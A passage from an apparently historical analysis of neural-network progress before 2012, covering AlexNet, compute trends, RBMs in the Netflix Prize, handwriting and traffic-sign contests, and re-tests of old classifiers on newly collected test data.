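None of these explains the win. If the effects of the first five simply added up, removing them all would raise the top-1 error on the 2010 test pictures from 37.5% to about 43.5%, still lower than the 45.7% of the best hand-engineered system. The table has no figures for the ingredients that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues write only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that they would have needed much smaller networks without the random sections. They did not publish results for training on fewer photographs.

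Their cards were GTX 580s, which the Swiss group had also used in January 2011. If the speed-up was also 10 to 60 times, one training run on a single processor would have taken between four months and two years. A company could shorten that by using more machines. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 processor cores, mostly to see what it would learn from unlabelled images. Few university groups could have done the same, but they could afford two graphics cards.

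### Computation before 2012

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation researchers used to train 123 notable systems. Training computation doubled about every 21 months up to 2009, roughly as fast as chips improved, and about every six months from 2010. Growth sped up without a noticeable jump in the amount of computation, and dividing the periods at 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed either rate.

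In an appendix, they argue that the deep learning era began around 2010 rather than with AlexNet. Raina's group had already trained a deep belief network with 100 million weights, Cireşan's had trained a plain network with nine hidden layers, and researchers had been using graphics cards for years. Speech researchers were also turning to deep networks between 2009 and early 2012. AlexNet was therefore not a major advance in size, depth or hardware taken separately, but it seems to have been the first network to combine them with over a million labelled photographs. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the combination, because Raina's network was larger but has no benchmark score to compare.

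The evidence on computation is also thin for this period. The dataset compiled by Sevilla and colleagues includes only 19 systems from before 2010, spread across nearly six decades and every kind of task, and just seven more from 2010 and 2011. It counts only the computation used in the final training run, because papers rarely report failed or exploratory runs. Faster graphics cards may have helped as much by allowing more experiments as by allowing larger networks, but the dataset would not show this.

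### Efficient coding or new science

Schmidhuber, a co-author of the Swiss papers, concluded in 2014 that their graphics-processor networks were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense" but one in efficient coding. His 2013 history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, describes the best image networks as combining "two ancient concepts", backpropagation and a convolutional design from around 1980.

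The 2010 MNIST result supports him, since almost nothing in it was new except the speed. His case is weaker for 2011 and 2012. By his own dates, nobody trained a convolutional network with max-pooling by backpropagation until 2007, so that combination was recent even if its parts were old, and dropout was newer still. Rectified units are hard to classify, because they are a change of method whose main benefit was to save computation. At the pre-2010 rate of growth, hardware would have taken four and a half years to become six times as fast.

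### Error against computation

For plain networks on MNIST, the first four rows of the 2010 table roughly fit a smooth decline in error with computation. Each doubling of training time goes with a 14% lower error, so the error is approximately proportional to C^(−0.21), where C is the amount of computation.

Simard's plain network of 2003 had about 0.7 million weights and, by Keysers's estimate, was trained on around 1,000 versions of each of the 60,000 digits. That amounts to about 4 × 10¹³ adjustments to individual weights. The best network of 2010 made more than 10¹⁵, at least 25 times as many. By the formula, 25 times the computation should halve the error from 0.70% to 0.35%, and the 2010 network's error was 0.35%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the 2003 figure is rough and an error rate of 0.35% is uncertain by about six misread digits, but there is no sign of a jump. Most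 of the extra computation came from the move to a graphics card. An ordinary processor would have done a fortieth of the work in the same five days, and the formula then gives an error of nearly 0.8%, no better than in 2003.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, tripling the number of maps in 2011 reduced the error by less than 2% per doubling of computation, after which the error stopped falling. At that rate, no plausible amount of hardware would have lowered the error from 19.5% to the 11% reached in 2012. Better methods and averaging several networks must account for most of that fall, so the CIFAR-10 curve would drop sharply even when plotted against computation. For ImageNet, the 2012 network gives only one point, which is not enough to show how error changed with computation.

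Where researchers kept the design fixed, as with plain networks on MNIST, neural network results therefore probably follow a smoother curve when plotted against computation than against years. This is probably not true where they were changing the design quickly. Too few papers report training times and hardware to settle the matter for other benchmarks, and almost none report how many runs came before the published one. The most useful missing result would be an ImageNet score for a convolutional network designed in, say, 2006 and trained on the same photographs as AlexNet with as much computation, because the difference between the two scores would measure the effect of the design alone.

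## Restricted Boltzmann machines in the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The contest ran until 2009 and, unlike MNIST or TIMIT, kept the test answers secret. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), over 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winning teams of all three years used restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), the same two-layer networks that researchers were stacking to pretrain deep networks.

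### The contest

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars by 480,189 anonymous customers of 17,770 films. According to *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), the company also set aside up to nine of each customer's most recent ratings and divided them at random into three parts. It published one part in full, so that teams could check their models, and withheld the ratings in the other two, about 2.8 million in all, which teams had to predict. Netflix posted each team's error on one of these halves, called the "quiz" set, on a public leaderboard, and used the other half to decide the prize. Nobody outside Netflix knew which ratings were in which half, so tuning a model to the leaderboard would not help in the final judging.

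The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring gives large errors more weight. If three predictions are off by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average error is one star, but the average squared error is 1.5 and the RMSE is 1.22.

Always guessing a film's average rating gave an RMSE of about 1.05 on the quiz half. Cinematch scored 0.9514. The million-dollar prize required a 10% improvement, to 0.8563, a reduction of less than a tenth of a star. Such small differences were measurable because each half had 1.4 million ratings, enough that chance moves an RMSE of 0.89 by only about 0.0005.

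### Matrix factorisation

The most successful single method was matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky judged it superior to the older practice of looking up similar films or customers in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). It gives every customer and every film a list of numbers, often 20 to 200. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results, usually on top of a baseline. In Koren's example of a baseline, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. If Joe's numbers were, say, 0.8 and −0.3 and the film's were 0.5 and 1.0, their products would add up to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the prediction would be 4.0 stars. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. They start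 random, and the program adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the known ratings, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting.

### An RBM for each customer

An ordinary RBM needs a value for every visible unit, but about 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton (2007) handled this in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* by giving each customer a separate RBM with visible units only for the films that customer had rated. The machines share their weights, so two customers who rated *Titanic* use the same weights for it, though the hidden units that turn on differ between customers.

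Each film has a five-way visible unit, one value per star rating, with a separate weight from each value to each hidden unit. If a customer gave film i the rating rᵢ, hidden unit j comes on with probability

pⱼ = σ(aⱼ + Σᵢ W(i, rᵢ, j))

where the sum covers only the films that the customer rated. To predict the rating of a new film q, the program goes back down and gives each possible rating k a probability proportional to

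exp(b(q, k) + Σⱼ pⱼW(q, k, j))

The restricted Boltzmann machine then predicts the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If one to five stars have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the prediction is 3.7. This worked better than choosing the most probable rating, which here is four stars. The team trained the weights by contrastive divergence, reconstructing only the ratings that users had given.

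With 100 hidden units, the RBM had about 9 million weights. A "factored" version replaced the large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones, so a machine with 500 hidden units needed about 2.7 million weights instead of 44 million. It also learned faster. Replacing the on-off hidden units with units that could take any value made the model much closer to linear and raised the error substantially.

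The team also used the list of which customers had rated which test films, which Netflix had to provide in order to ask for predictions. This list is informative because people do not choose films at random. As the paper notes, someone who has rated "Rocky 5" has already revealed a good deal about their taste. The "conditional" RBM therefore adds an extra weight to the input of each hidden unit for every film that the customer rated, even if the rating itself is unknown. This cut the error significantly. Salakhutdinov and Mnih, in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, later measured how much such information helps, using a form of factorisation and a small, difficult sample of the data. When they deleted customers' ratings and kept only the list of films, the RMSE for those customers was 1.051, compared with 1.073 for predicting each film's average. A recommender in daily use benefits less,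 because it has to make its prediction before the customer picks the film.

### Two models and their average

Salakhutdinov and colleagues competed as the team ML@UToronto. Their best RBM was slightly more accurate than matrix factorisation on the validation ratings that Netflix published. Combining several RBMs and several factorisation models gave predictions more than 6% better than those of Netflix's own system, Cinematch. A later combination of RBMs with improved factorisation models had a root-mean-square error of 0.8861, nearly 7% better than Cinematch.

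The clearest figures for single models come from Netflix's examination of the two best algorithms in the 2007 winner's entry, described in *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013). Factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914 and the RBM 0.8990, but a weighted average of their predictions had an RMSE of 0.88. Adding the RBM thus reduced the error by about 0.011, or an eighth of the distance from Cinematch to the million-dollar target.

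Averaging helps because some of the two models' mistakes cancel. In this invented example, both models miss every rating by exactly one star:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Model 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |

On films B and C the models err in opposite directions, and the average is exactly right. On films A and D they make the same mistake, so averaging does nothing. In general, if two models have the same RMSE, s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an RMSE of

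s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

The RMSE falls by 29% if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and not at all if they are identical (ρ = 1). Netflix's figures imply a correlation of about 0.93, assuming equal weights. The RBM and factorisation therefore made mostly the same mistakes, probably because much of the error came from ratings that no model could have predicted. Their errors still differed enough that combining the two models reduced the RMSE by more than most improvements to a single model did.

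### RBMs in the winning entries

BellKor, a team at AT&T, won the first yearly Progress Prize in 2007 with an 8.43% improvement. Its entry combined 107 sets of predictions. According to *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), a blog summary of the team's paper, 16 came from RBMs and 30 from factorisation. Many of the 107 added very little. A blend of three reached an RMSE of 0.8793, a 7.6% improvement, and the team wrote that in hindsight it would have dropped many of the others. It advised developing substantially different approaches rather than refining a single one. The runners-up also used RBMs, which Lin, Mackey and Weiss list among their methods in *The Dinosaur Planet Approach to the Netflix Prize*.

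In 2008 BellKor teamed up with BigChaos, a pair of Austrian researchers, and won with an RMSE of 0.8616 (Töscher and Jahrer, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008*, 2008). BellKor contributed a blend of over 100 results, many of them from the previous year (*The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize*, 2008). BigChaos had three kinds of RBM, one of which reversed the design by using an RBM for each film, with the customers who had rated it as the visible units.

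A third team joined for the final year, and the combined group passed the 10% mark in June 2009. Koren contributed seven new RBM predictors and 11 new factorisation predictors to the blend, which also kept RBMs from earlier years. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain that the most useful predictors balanced accuracy with being different from the rest. Koren therefore deliberately trained some RBMs for too long. One reached its lowest error, 0.8928, after 90 passes through the data, and he included both that version and the version after 140 passes, which had an error of 0.8949.

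RBMs were also useful as a first step for other methods. A neighbour method predicts a customer's rating of a film from that customer's ratings of similar films. Several teams ran such methods on an RBM's leftover errors instead of on the ratings. In data from the ELF project, which tested ways of blending Netflix predictions, an RBM had an error of 0.9123, which a neighbour method reduced to 0.8970. Factorisation with 300 numbers per customer had an error of 0.9074. These figures are for the published check ratings, on which errors were usually somewhat higher than on the leaderboard.

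By 2009 neural networks were also used for some of the blending. Koren used hundreds of small decision trees to combine the predictors and found this less accurate than BigChaos's neural networks. He also gave the trees a 20-number description of each customer, so that the weight on each predictor could vary from person to person. The error fell only from 0.8664 to 0.8661, whether the description came from an RBM's hidden units or from factorisation.

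### What Netflix put into use

Netflix adopted both the RBM and factorisation from the 2007 entry. Its engineers first had to make them handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and adapt as members added new ones. Amatriain reports that both were still in the recommendation system in 2013. Netflix was therefore using a neural network commercially before and after the ImageNet result of 2012. Few people may have thought of it as a neural network, since Salakhutdinov and colleagues had introduced the RBM to this audience as a "two-layer undirected graphical model".

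Netflix never adopted the blend that won the million-dollar prize. According to Amatriain, its extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The business had also changed since Netflix started streaming films in 2007. Orr and Kang point out that by 2009 the company could see what customers played, paused and finished, which mattered more for recommendations than their star ratings.

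### Errors from 2007 to 2009

The table shows the RMSE on the quiz half. The single-model figures are Amatriain's for 2007 and Koren's for 2009.

| Year | Best RBM alone | Best factorisation alone | Winning blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.8990 | 0.8914 | 0.8712 |
| 2008 | – | – | 0.8616 |
| 2009 | 0.8928 | 0.8762 | 0.8563 or lower |

After the first year, the winning error fell by about 1% a year or less, and no single step stands out. The first year's gain was much larger, but Cinematch was easy to beat. Koren later did so, with an RMSE of 0.9278, using a model that ignored individual taste. The model corrected only for generous and harsh customers, well-liked films, changes over time and how many films the customer had rated that day.

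RBMs contributed to the winning entries throughout these small steps, but the leaderboard showed only the scores of the blends. Neural networks never overtook the alternatives, as was also the case for language models on the Penn Treebank, where mixtures also had the best scores. The Netflix record is therefore a clear example of a neural method that was useful for years without causing a sudden improvement in the scores. It is less clear how much worse the blends would have been without RBMs. Adding one to factorisation gave a gain of 0.011, but that is probably too high an estimate for the full blends, because a neighbour method or another dissimilar model could have supplied part of the gain.

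On its own, the RBM improved by 0.7% in two years while factorisation improved by 1.7%, so the gap between them more than doubled. The gap was still there between models of similar size. In 2009, factorisation with 200 numbers per customer had an error of 0.8777, against 0.8928 for an RBM with 200 hidden units. Koren obtained the RBM's improvement by giving its visible units the same sort of corrections for customers, dates and busy days that had helped his other models, so it owed little to advances in neural networks. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* (2010) gives a similar ranking, with errors of about 0.90 for both the RBM and basic factorisation and about 0.88 for an extended version of factorisation.

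This does not show that deep networks were also improving slowly. These RBMs had a single hidden layer, and the benchmark may have left little room for any method to improve sharply. People rate inconsistently, and a customer might give the same film four stars one week and three the next. Amatriain notes that the resulting limit on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold, so even a far better model might have scored only slightly better.

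Salakhutdinov and colleagues intended to build deeper models. They proposed turning the RBM into an autoencoder and fine-tuning it with backpropagation, but reported that overfitting became a problem. They were also exploring stacks of RBMs, which they hoped would help on film ratings as they had on MNIST. Koren's RBMs of 2009 still had one hidden layer, and in 2011 an RBM again supplemented other models in a contest to predict music ratings. Chen's *Our Solution on Track 1* describes a blend of 95 models from National Taiwan University and lists an RBM trained on the errors of other models among the ideas that worked.

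## Handwriting and traffic-sign contests with hidden test sets, 2009 to 2011

The Netflix Prize kept its test answers secret, but neural networks mattered in it only as parts of large blends of models. From 2009 to 2011, several smaller handwriting and traffic-sign recognition contests compared neural networks directly with other methods on test data the entrants had not seen.

A contest with a hidden test set gives more reliable evidence than a record on a public one. It prevents the kind of selection that made the 2009 deep belief network look about half a point better on TIMIT than it was. The organisers also score every entry by the same rule at about the same time. But the results show only how the entrants compared on one date.

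### Reading words without separating the letters

In joined-up writing, a program can't easily recognise a letter without first finding where it begins and ends, or find those points without first recognising the letter. Mioulet, Bideault and colleagues (2015), in *BLSTM-CTC Combination Strategies for Off-line Handwriting Recognition*, call this Sayre's paradox. The usual workaround was to apply a hidden Markov model to features from a narrow window that slid across the word, much as speech recognisers applied one to frames of sound.

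Alex Graves of the Technical University of Munich used recurrent networks instead. They took in raw pixels, and their long short-term memory cells passed information horizontally and vertically across the image. They gradually merged neighbouring positions until the word became a single sequence of steps. At each step, the output layer gave a probability to every character and to a "blank", meaning no decision.

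A path is one choice of character or blank at each step. To turn a path into a word, the program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so that with "–" for blank, "cc–a–tt" becomes "cat". The probability of a word is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

P(word) = Σ p₁(c₁) × p₂(c₂) × … × p_T(c_T)

Suppose there are two steps. The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 at the first step and 0.3 at the second, and gives the blank 0.4 and 0.7. The paths "aa", "a–" and "–a" all reduce to "a", so the total probability of "a" is 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.72. Backpropagation raises this total for the correct word without anyone having to mark where each letter starts. The 2008 network that reached an error of 24.6% on TIMIT was trained the same way. If there is a dictionary, the program picks the most probable word in it.

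### The handwriting contests of 2009

Graves entered four contests at the 2009 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR). The table shows error rates in per cent, based on the results that Graves reproduces in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

| Task | Graves's best network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic town names, images | 6.6 | 10.6 |
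| French words, dictionary of 100 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| French words, dictionary of 1,612 | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| French words, dictionary of 5,534 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Farsi and Arabic letters | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Farsi and Arabic digits | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Arabic town names, pen movements | 4.3 | 1.0 |

In the first contest, programs had to identify 937 Tunisian towns from their handwritten names. Graves's largest network made 37% fewer mistakes than the best rival and took about a seventh of the time. It kept its lead on a second test set, written in the United Arab Emirates, with an error rate of 18.9% against 23.3%.

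The French contest used words cut from handwritten correspondence, and Grosicki and El Abed (2009), in *ICDAR 2009 Handwriting Recognition Competition*, report that it drew ten systems. Graves's network roughly halved the runner-up's error with each dictionary, but the other entries were also far apart. With the largest dictionary, the runner-up trailed Graves's network by 7.8 points and led third place by 6.9.

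Memory cells and the blank-based output layer did not guarantee such a lead. Mioulet and colleagues later applied both to the French task with the middle dictionary, using a sliding window instead of a network that scans the image in two dimensions. With a single type of feature, their networks had error rates of 12.5% to 13.2%, barely better than the 2009 runner-up's, and their best combination reached 9.5%. They had done little tuning, so it is hard to say how much of Graves's margin came from the two-dimensional design and how much from careful tuning.

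Graves's third win, on letters, was much narrower and did not involve joined-up writing. The gap was 0.6 points, which is still too large to be due to chance because the test set had 107,992 letters. On digits, his network came third of four. He also lost clearly when the input was a recording of the pen's movements, where the company VisionObjects made about a quarter as many mistakes with a much faster program. Graves thought his networks would probably have done better with separate labels for the different forms an Arabic letter takes within a word. Because of these losses, counting only the victories would exaggerate how far recurrent networks led in 2009.

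The Arabic image contest was also held in 2005 and 2007, so it offers some evidence about the rate of progress. El Abed and Märgner (2011), in *ICDAR 2009-Arabic handwriting recognition competition*, report a "continuous improvement" of more than 5% from one contest to the next. The winning error fell from 12.8% in 2007 to 6.6% in 2009, a drop of 6.2 points, which roughly fits that pattern. The best rival in 2009 was only 2.2 points better than the 2007 winner. If the test sets were about equally hard, neural networks seem to have kept the lowest error falling at about its old rate while other methods were slowing down.

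The network's own improvement was smaller. A network of the same kind, tested after the 2007 contest, had an error of 8.6%, as did two smaller networks that Graves entered in 2009. His winning network had twice as many units in each hidden layer, which lowered the error by the remaining two percentage points.

### Chinese characters in 2011

Chinese is a harder test because it has so many characters, 3,755 in the standard set that researchers used. *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011) reports results for 25 systems submitted by eight groups. The lowest error rates were 7.8% for images of single characters, 4.2% for single characters recorded as pen movements, and 22.7% for images of running text. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, lists this contest as the first that his group's convolutional networks won,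 presumably for images of single characters.

On public data from the same source, Cireşan and colleagues had an error of 6.5% on images, against 10.0% for the best earlier method, which extracted features and compressed them before classifying. On recorded pen movements, they reduced the error from 7.6% to 5.6%, even though they drew the movements as pictures and discarded the order of the strokes. The winner of the contest's pen-movement task had a lower error, though on different characters.

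A similar contest a year earlier drew nine systems from four groups. *Chinese handwriting recognition contest 2010* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2010) reports a best score of a little over 92%, probably for pen movements, which are easier to recognise than images. If so, the error on that task nearly halved in one year. Part of the gain may have come from having twice as many groups in 2011 and from the large new training databases the organisers had released.

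### The German traffic-sign contest

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a contest at the 2011 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, used pictures from about ten hours of video filmed from a car in 2010. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, explain that a slow-moving car records many nearly identical pictures of each sign it passes. They therefore kept exactly 30 pictures of each sign, evenly spaced over the car's approach. This left 51,840 pictures of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes, such as a particular speed limit or a warning of deer. They put all pictures of the same physical sign in the same part of the dataset, so a program could not do well by recognising a sign from its training set.

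The organisers also supplied precomputed image features for people without experience in image processing. The most popular were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in small cells of a picture, much as SIFT does.

More than 20 teams entered the online preliminary phase of the German traffic-sign contest. Cireşan's group came first with an error rate of 1.02%, and Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University came second with 1.03%, a difference of about one image. The best non-neural entry, a support vector machine from Leuven that used HOG features, had an error rate of 2.12%. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues reported these results in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011).

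The winning entry averaged the outputs of a convolutional network on raw pixels and a small plain network trained on the supplied HOG features. Adding the second network improved the result slightly. The New York network did practically as well using only the colour pictures, so an error of about 1% did not require hand-engineered features.

The preliminary phase was not a strict hidden test either. Teams had the test pictures for three days and could have labelled them by hand. The website also reported each score immediately, and a few teams submitted many entries that seemed to differ only in their settings, until the organisers imposed a limit of ten entries. To rule out cheating, the organisers held a final at the conference with new pictures. The table gives error rates for both phases.

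| Entrant | Preliminary error (%) | Final error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cireşan's group, committee | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Best single person | – | 0.78 |
| Average person | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 1.03 | 1.69 |
| Leuven, support vector machine | 2.12 | – |
| CAOR, random forest | – | 3.86 |
| Organisers' best linear classifier | 3.68 | 4.32 |

Schmidhuber gives the winning error as 0.56%, but the organisers' 0.54% matches the 68 mistakes in 12,630 pictures that Cireşan and colleagues report. The difference is two or three pictures. For the final, the group dropped the plain network and averaged the outputs of 25 convolutional networks, trained on the original pictures and on four versions with adjusted contrast. The committee's confidence was usually low when its answer was wrong. Leaving the least certain 1% of pictures unclassified reduced the error to 0.24%,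 which would be useful in a car, where the camera captures each sign many times.

The final test pictures were probably harder. The organisers' linear classifier did worse on them with every set of HOG features, although programs could now train on about 50% more pictures. The committee still halved its error, but the New York team's error rose, even though the team had switched to greyscale after finding that it gave better results than colour.

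A random forest of 500 decision trees using HOG features came third. Its error was seven times the committee's, but this exaggerates the gap between neural and other methods. The Leuven team had made only about twice as many mistakes as the winner in the preliminary phase. It was not in the top three in the final, so it either did not take part or did much worse than before.

### How well people did

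To measure human error, the organisers first split the test set among 32 people, who classified about 400 pictures each. Their average error was 1.16%. Some people may have received harder pictures than others, so the organisers also gave eight people the same 500 pictures and asked the most accurate of them to classify the whole test set over several sessions. That person's error was 0.78%.

The organisers' earlier paper gives the average human accuracy in the preliminary phase as 99.81%, almost certainly a misprint for 98.81%. The lower figure fits the human average's place in the ranking and the scores for each type of sign. Some of the human errors were accidental double-clicks, which counted as wrong answers because the test program moved on after the first click.

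Schmidhuber describes the result as the first "superhuman visual pattern recognition" in an international contest, with half the error of human test subjects. That is correct for the average person, but the committee's 68 mistakes were only about 30% fewer than the best person's roughly 98. Stallkamp and colleagues calculate that if the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 1.4% of the time. The calculation treats every picture as independent, but the 12,630 pictures show only 421 signs, with about 30 pictures of each. The committee's lead over the best person was also about 30 pictures, and a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's mistakes. Its superiority to a careful person is therefore less certain than the calculation suggests.

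The committee and the best person also failed on different pictures. Over 70% of the person's mistakes were on speed limits, mostly in small pictures where the digits were hard to read. The person made no mistakes on pictures more than 45 pixels across, while the programs had trouble with very close signs, which the car's motion often blurred. The committee was therefore better than people at reading tiny, isolated pictures, but a driver could wait until the sign was closer.

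### Were these wins jumps?

Only the Arabic and Chinese contests had earlier rounds to compare with. For traffic signs, Stallkamp and colleagues list earlier systems with accuracies of 94% on 23 classes, 97% on six classes and 95.5% on 193 Spanish classes. These scores cannot serve as a starting point for a trend, because each team used its own pictures and it was not always clear whether pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and test sets.

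Networks could have been ahead on traffic signs for years without anyone testing them, so a large lead over the runner-up does not show a sudden improvement. The winning group halved its error between two phases less than nine months apart, but mainly by averaging more networks and adjusting the images in more ways. The group had already combined networks on MNIST, and a team's gains from combining them shrink after the first time.

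The runner-up, Sermanet and LeCun's network, fits a history of more gradual progress. It descended from LeNet-5 and added the rectification and normalisation that had more than doubled accuracy on Caltech-101 in 2009. It also passed the outputs of both early and late layers to the final classifier, so that the classifier could use fine details along with overall shape. Two laboratories with different convolutional designs took the first two places in both phases, so the result was unlikely to be one team's good luck. This also suggests that the methods were ready before the contest provided a common test.

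## New test data and retrained old networks

The contests of 2009 to 2011 kept their test sets hidden so that developers could not tune programs to them, but most neural network results from before 2012 come from public test sets. Developers had spent years choosing between programs by their scores on the same MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 pictures, so part of the fall in error might not carry over to new data. Some researchers later checked this by rescoring old methods on test data that nobody had tuned against. Others retrained old networks with newer techniques, more data or faster computers to find out what had limited their accuracy.

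### The lost MNIST digits

The 50,000 MNIST test digits that LeCun and his co-authors never published were later lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) rebuilt them from the original NIST collection. The old papers explained which digits to take but were vague about how to crop, shrink and centre them. Yadav and Bottou therefore guessed a procedure, matched its output to the published training digits one by one, and adjusted it until the pairs were nearly identical. The reconstruction was close enough that LeNet-5 had almost the same error rate on the published test digits (0.82%) as on the rebuilt versions of those digits (0.81%).

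The table shows error rates in per cent for programs trained on the usual MNIST training set.

| Method | Published 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the three most similar digits | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Plain network, 800 middle units | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18, a design from 2015 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11, a design from 2014 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
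| Three recent networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every method did worse on the recovered digits, but the order stayed the same except that the two networks from 2014 and 2015 swapped places. The gap between those two is too small to be meaningful. The combined networks' error is 71% lower than LeNet-5's on the published digits and 70% lower on the recovered ones.

Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is much milder than feared. Even this may overstate the problem, because the 10,000 published digits used to test all the methods may happen to be slightly easy, which would make every score look a little too good even if nobody had tuned a method to them. The gap is also no larger, in percentage points, for the recent networks than for the old ones.

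Comparisons between programs are more reliable than the error rates themselves. Suppose one program misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and another misreads 170, and that the first alone misreads 40 digits and the second alone misreads 10. The difference of 30 is 30/√50, or 4.2 standard deviations. Researchers who make many comparisons need a stricter threshold, because some differences will look convincing by luck, but this difference would still pass as one of about 4,500 comparisons. After only 50 experiments, though, the first program's true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%. The later MNIST records were much closer together than these two programs, so reuse of the test digits could still have affected their order. Yadav and Bottou did not rescore the record-setting networks of 2003 to 2012.

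### New pictures for CIFAR-10

Krizhevsky had taken the CIFAR-10 pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its makers gathered by typing nouns into search engines. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, took about 2,000 new pictures from the same collection. They traced each original picture to its search word and matched the proportions of these words in the new set, because the categories' contents are more unusual than their names suggest. The most common search word for aeroplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One team member selected pictures using the instructions originally given to student labellers, and another rejected doubtful ones. They ran no programs on the new pictures until the set was final.

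They then scored 30 programs, a few of which are in this table. The single-layer systems are similar to, but larger than, the one Coates's group built in 2011, and their filters are random patches from the training pictures.

| Program | Error on original pictures (%) | Error on new pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, 32,000 filters | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Single layer, 256,000 filters, mirrored copies | 14.4 | 26.9 |
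| Krizhevsky's convolutional network | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 6.5 | 14.8 |
| Best network tested | 2.9 | 7.0 |

Errors roughly doubled on the new pictures, but no program moved by more than four places in the ranking. Krizhevsky's network led the larger single-layer system by 2.9 points on the old pictures and by 4.4 on the new ones, so the neural networks' lead in 2012 was real. The single-layer system had also improved a lot, and its 14.4% error on the old pictures was well below the best neural result of 2011, 19.5%. This suggests that the rivals of neural networks had also been limited by computing power.

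The drop in accuracy could have had three causes: tuning to the old test pictures, a difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures, or chance. The new set is large enough to rule out chance. To look for tuning, Recht and his co-authors shuffled CIFAR-10's original training and test pictures together and divided them again. They retrained three networks on the new divisions, and the networks scored about as well as before. One that got 93.0% right on the official test set got between 93.5% and 94.0% on the new test sets. If years of selection had fitted these designs to the official test pictures, the networks should have done worse on other pictures. This is probably the best evidence that the CIFAR-10 test set was still sound.

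Other explanations accounted for little of the drop. About 800 of the official test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, but these could explain at most one point. Adjusting a network's settings for the new pictures gained 0.6 points. The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were harder, though the team could not say why, and people had no trouble recognising them.

In a follow-up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted a line to the CIFAR-10 scores:

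new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Each point gained on the old test set therefore came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. The team took this as evidence against overfitting, which should have made later programs gain less on new pictures because they had more chance to benefit from tuning. But from Krizhevsky's network to the best one, error fell proportionally less on the new pictures, by 69% compared with 75% on the old ones. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because a few pictures that nearly every program gets wrong would have the same effect.

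A straight-line relationship also makes the old curves easier to interpret. It enlarges gains but keeps the shape of the curves, so a plateau or jump in accuracy on the old test set would also appear on the new one.

### New photographs for ImageNet

The 2019 study also collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% to 56.0%. The error of a system using Fisher vectors, the hand-engineered method that AlexNet had beaten in 2012, rose from 64.9% to 75.9%, so this method lost about as much accuracy as the networks did. AlexNet stayed ahead by about 20 points, but this exaggerates its lead. Recht and colleagues had to write their own Fisher-vector program, and the program's top-5 accuracy was about 17 points lower than the published 2012 result.

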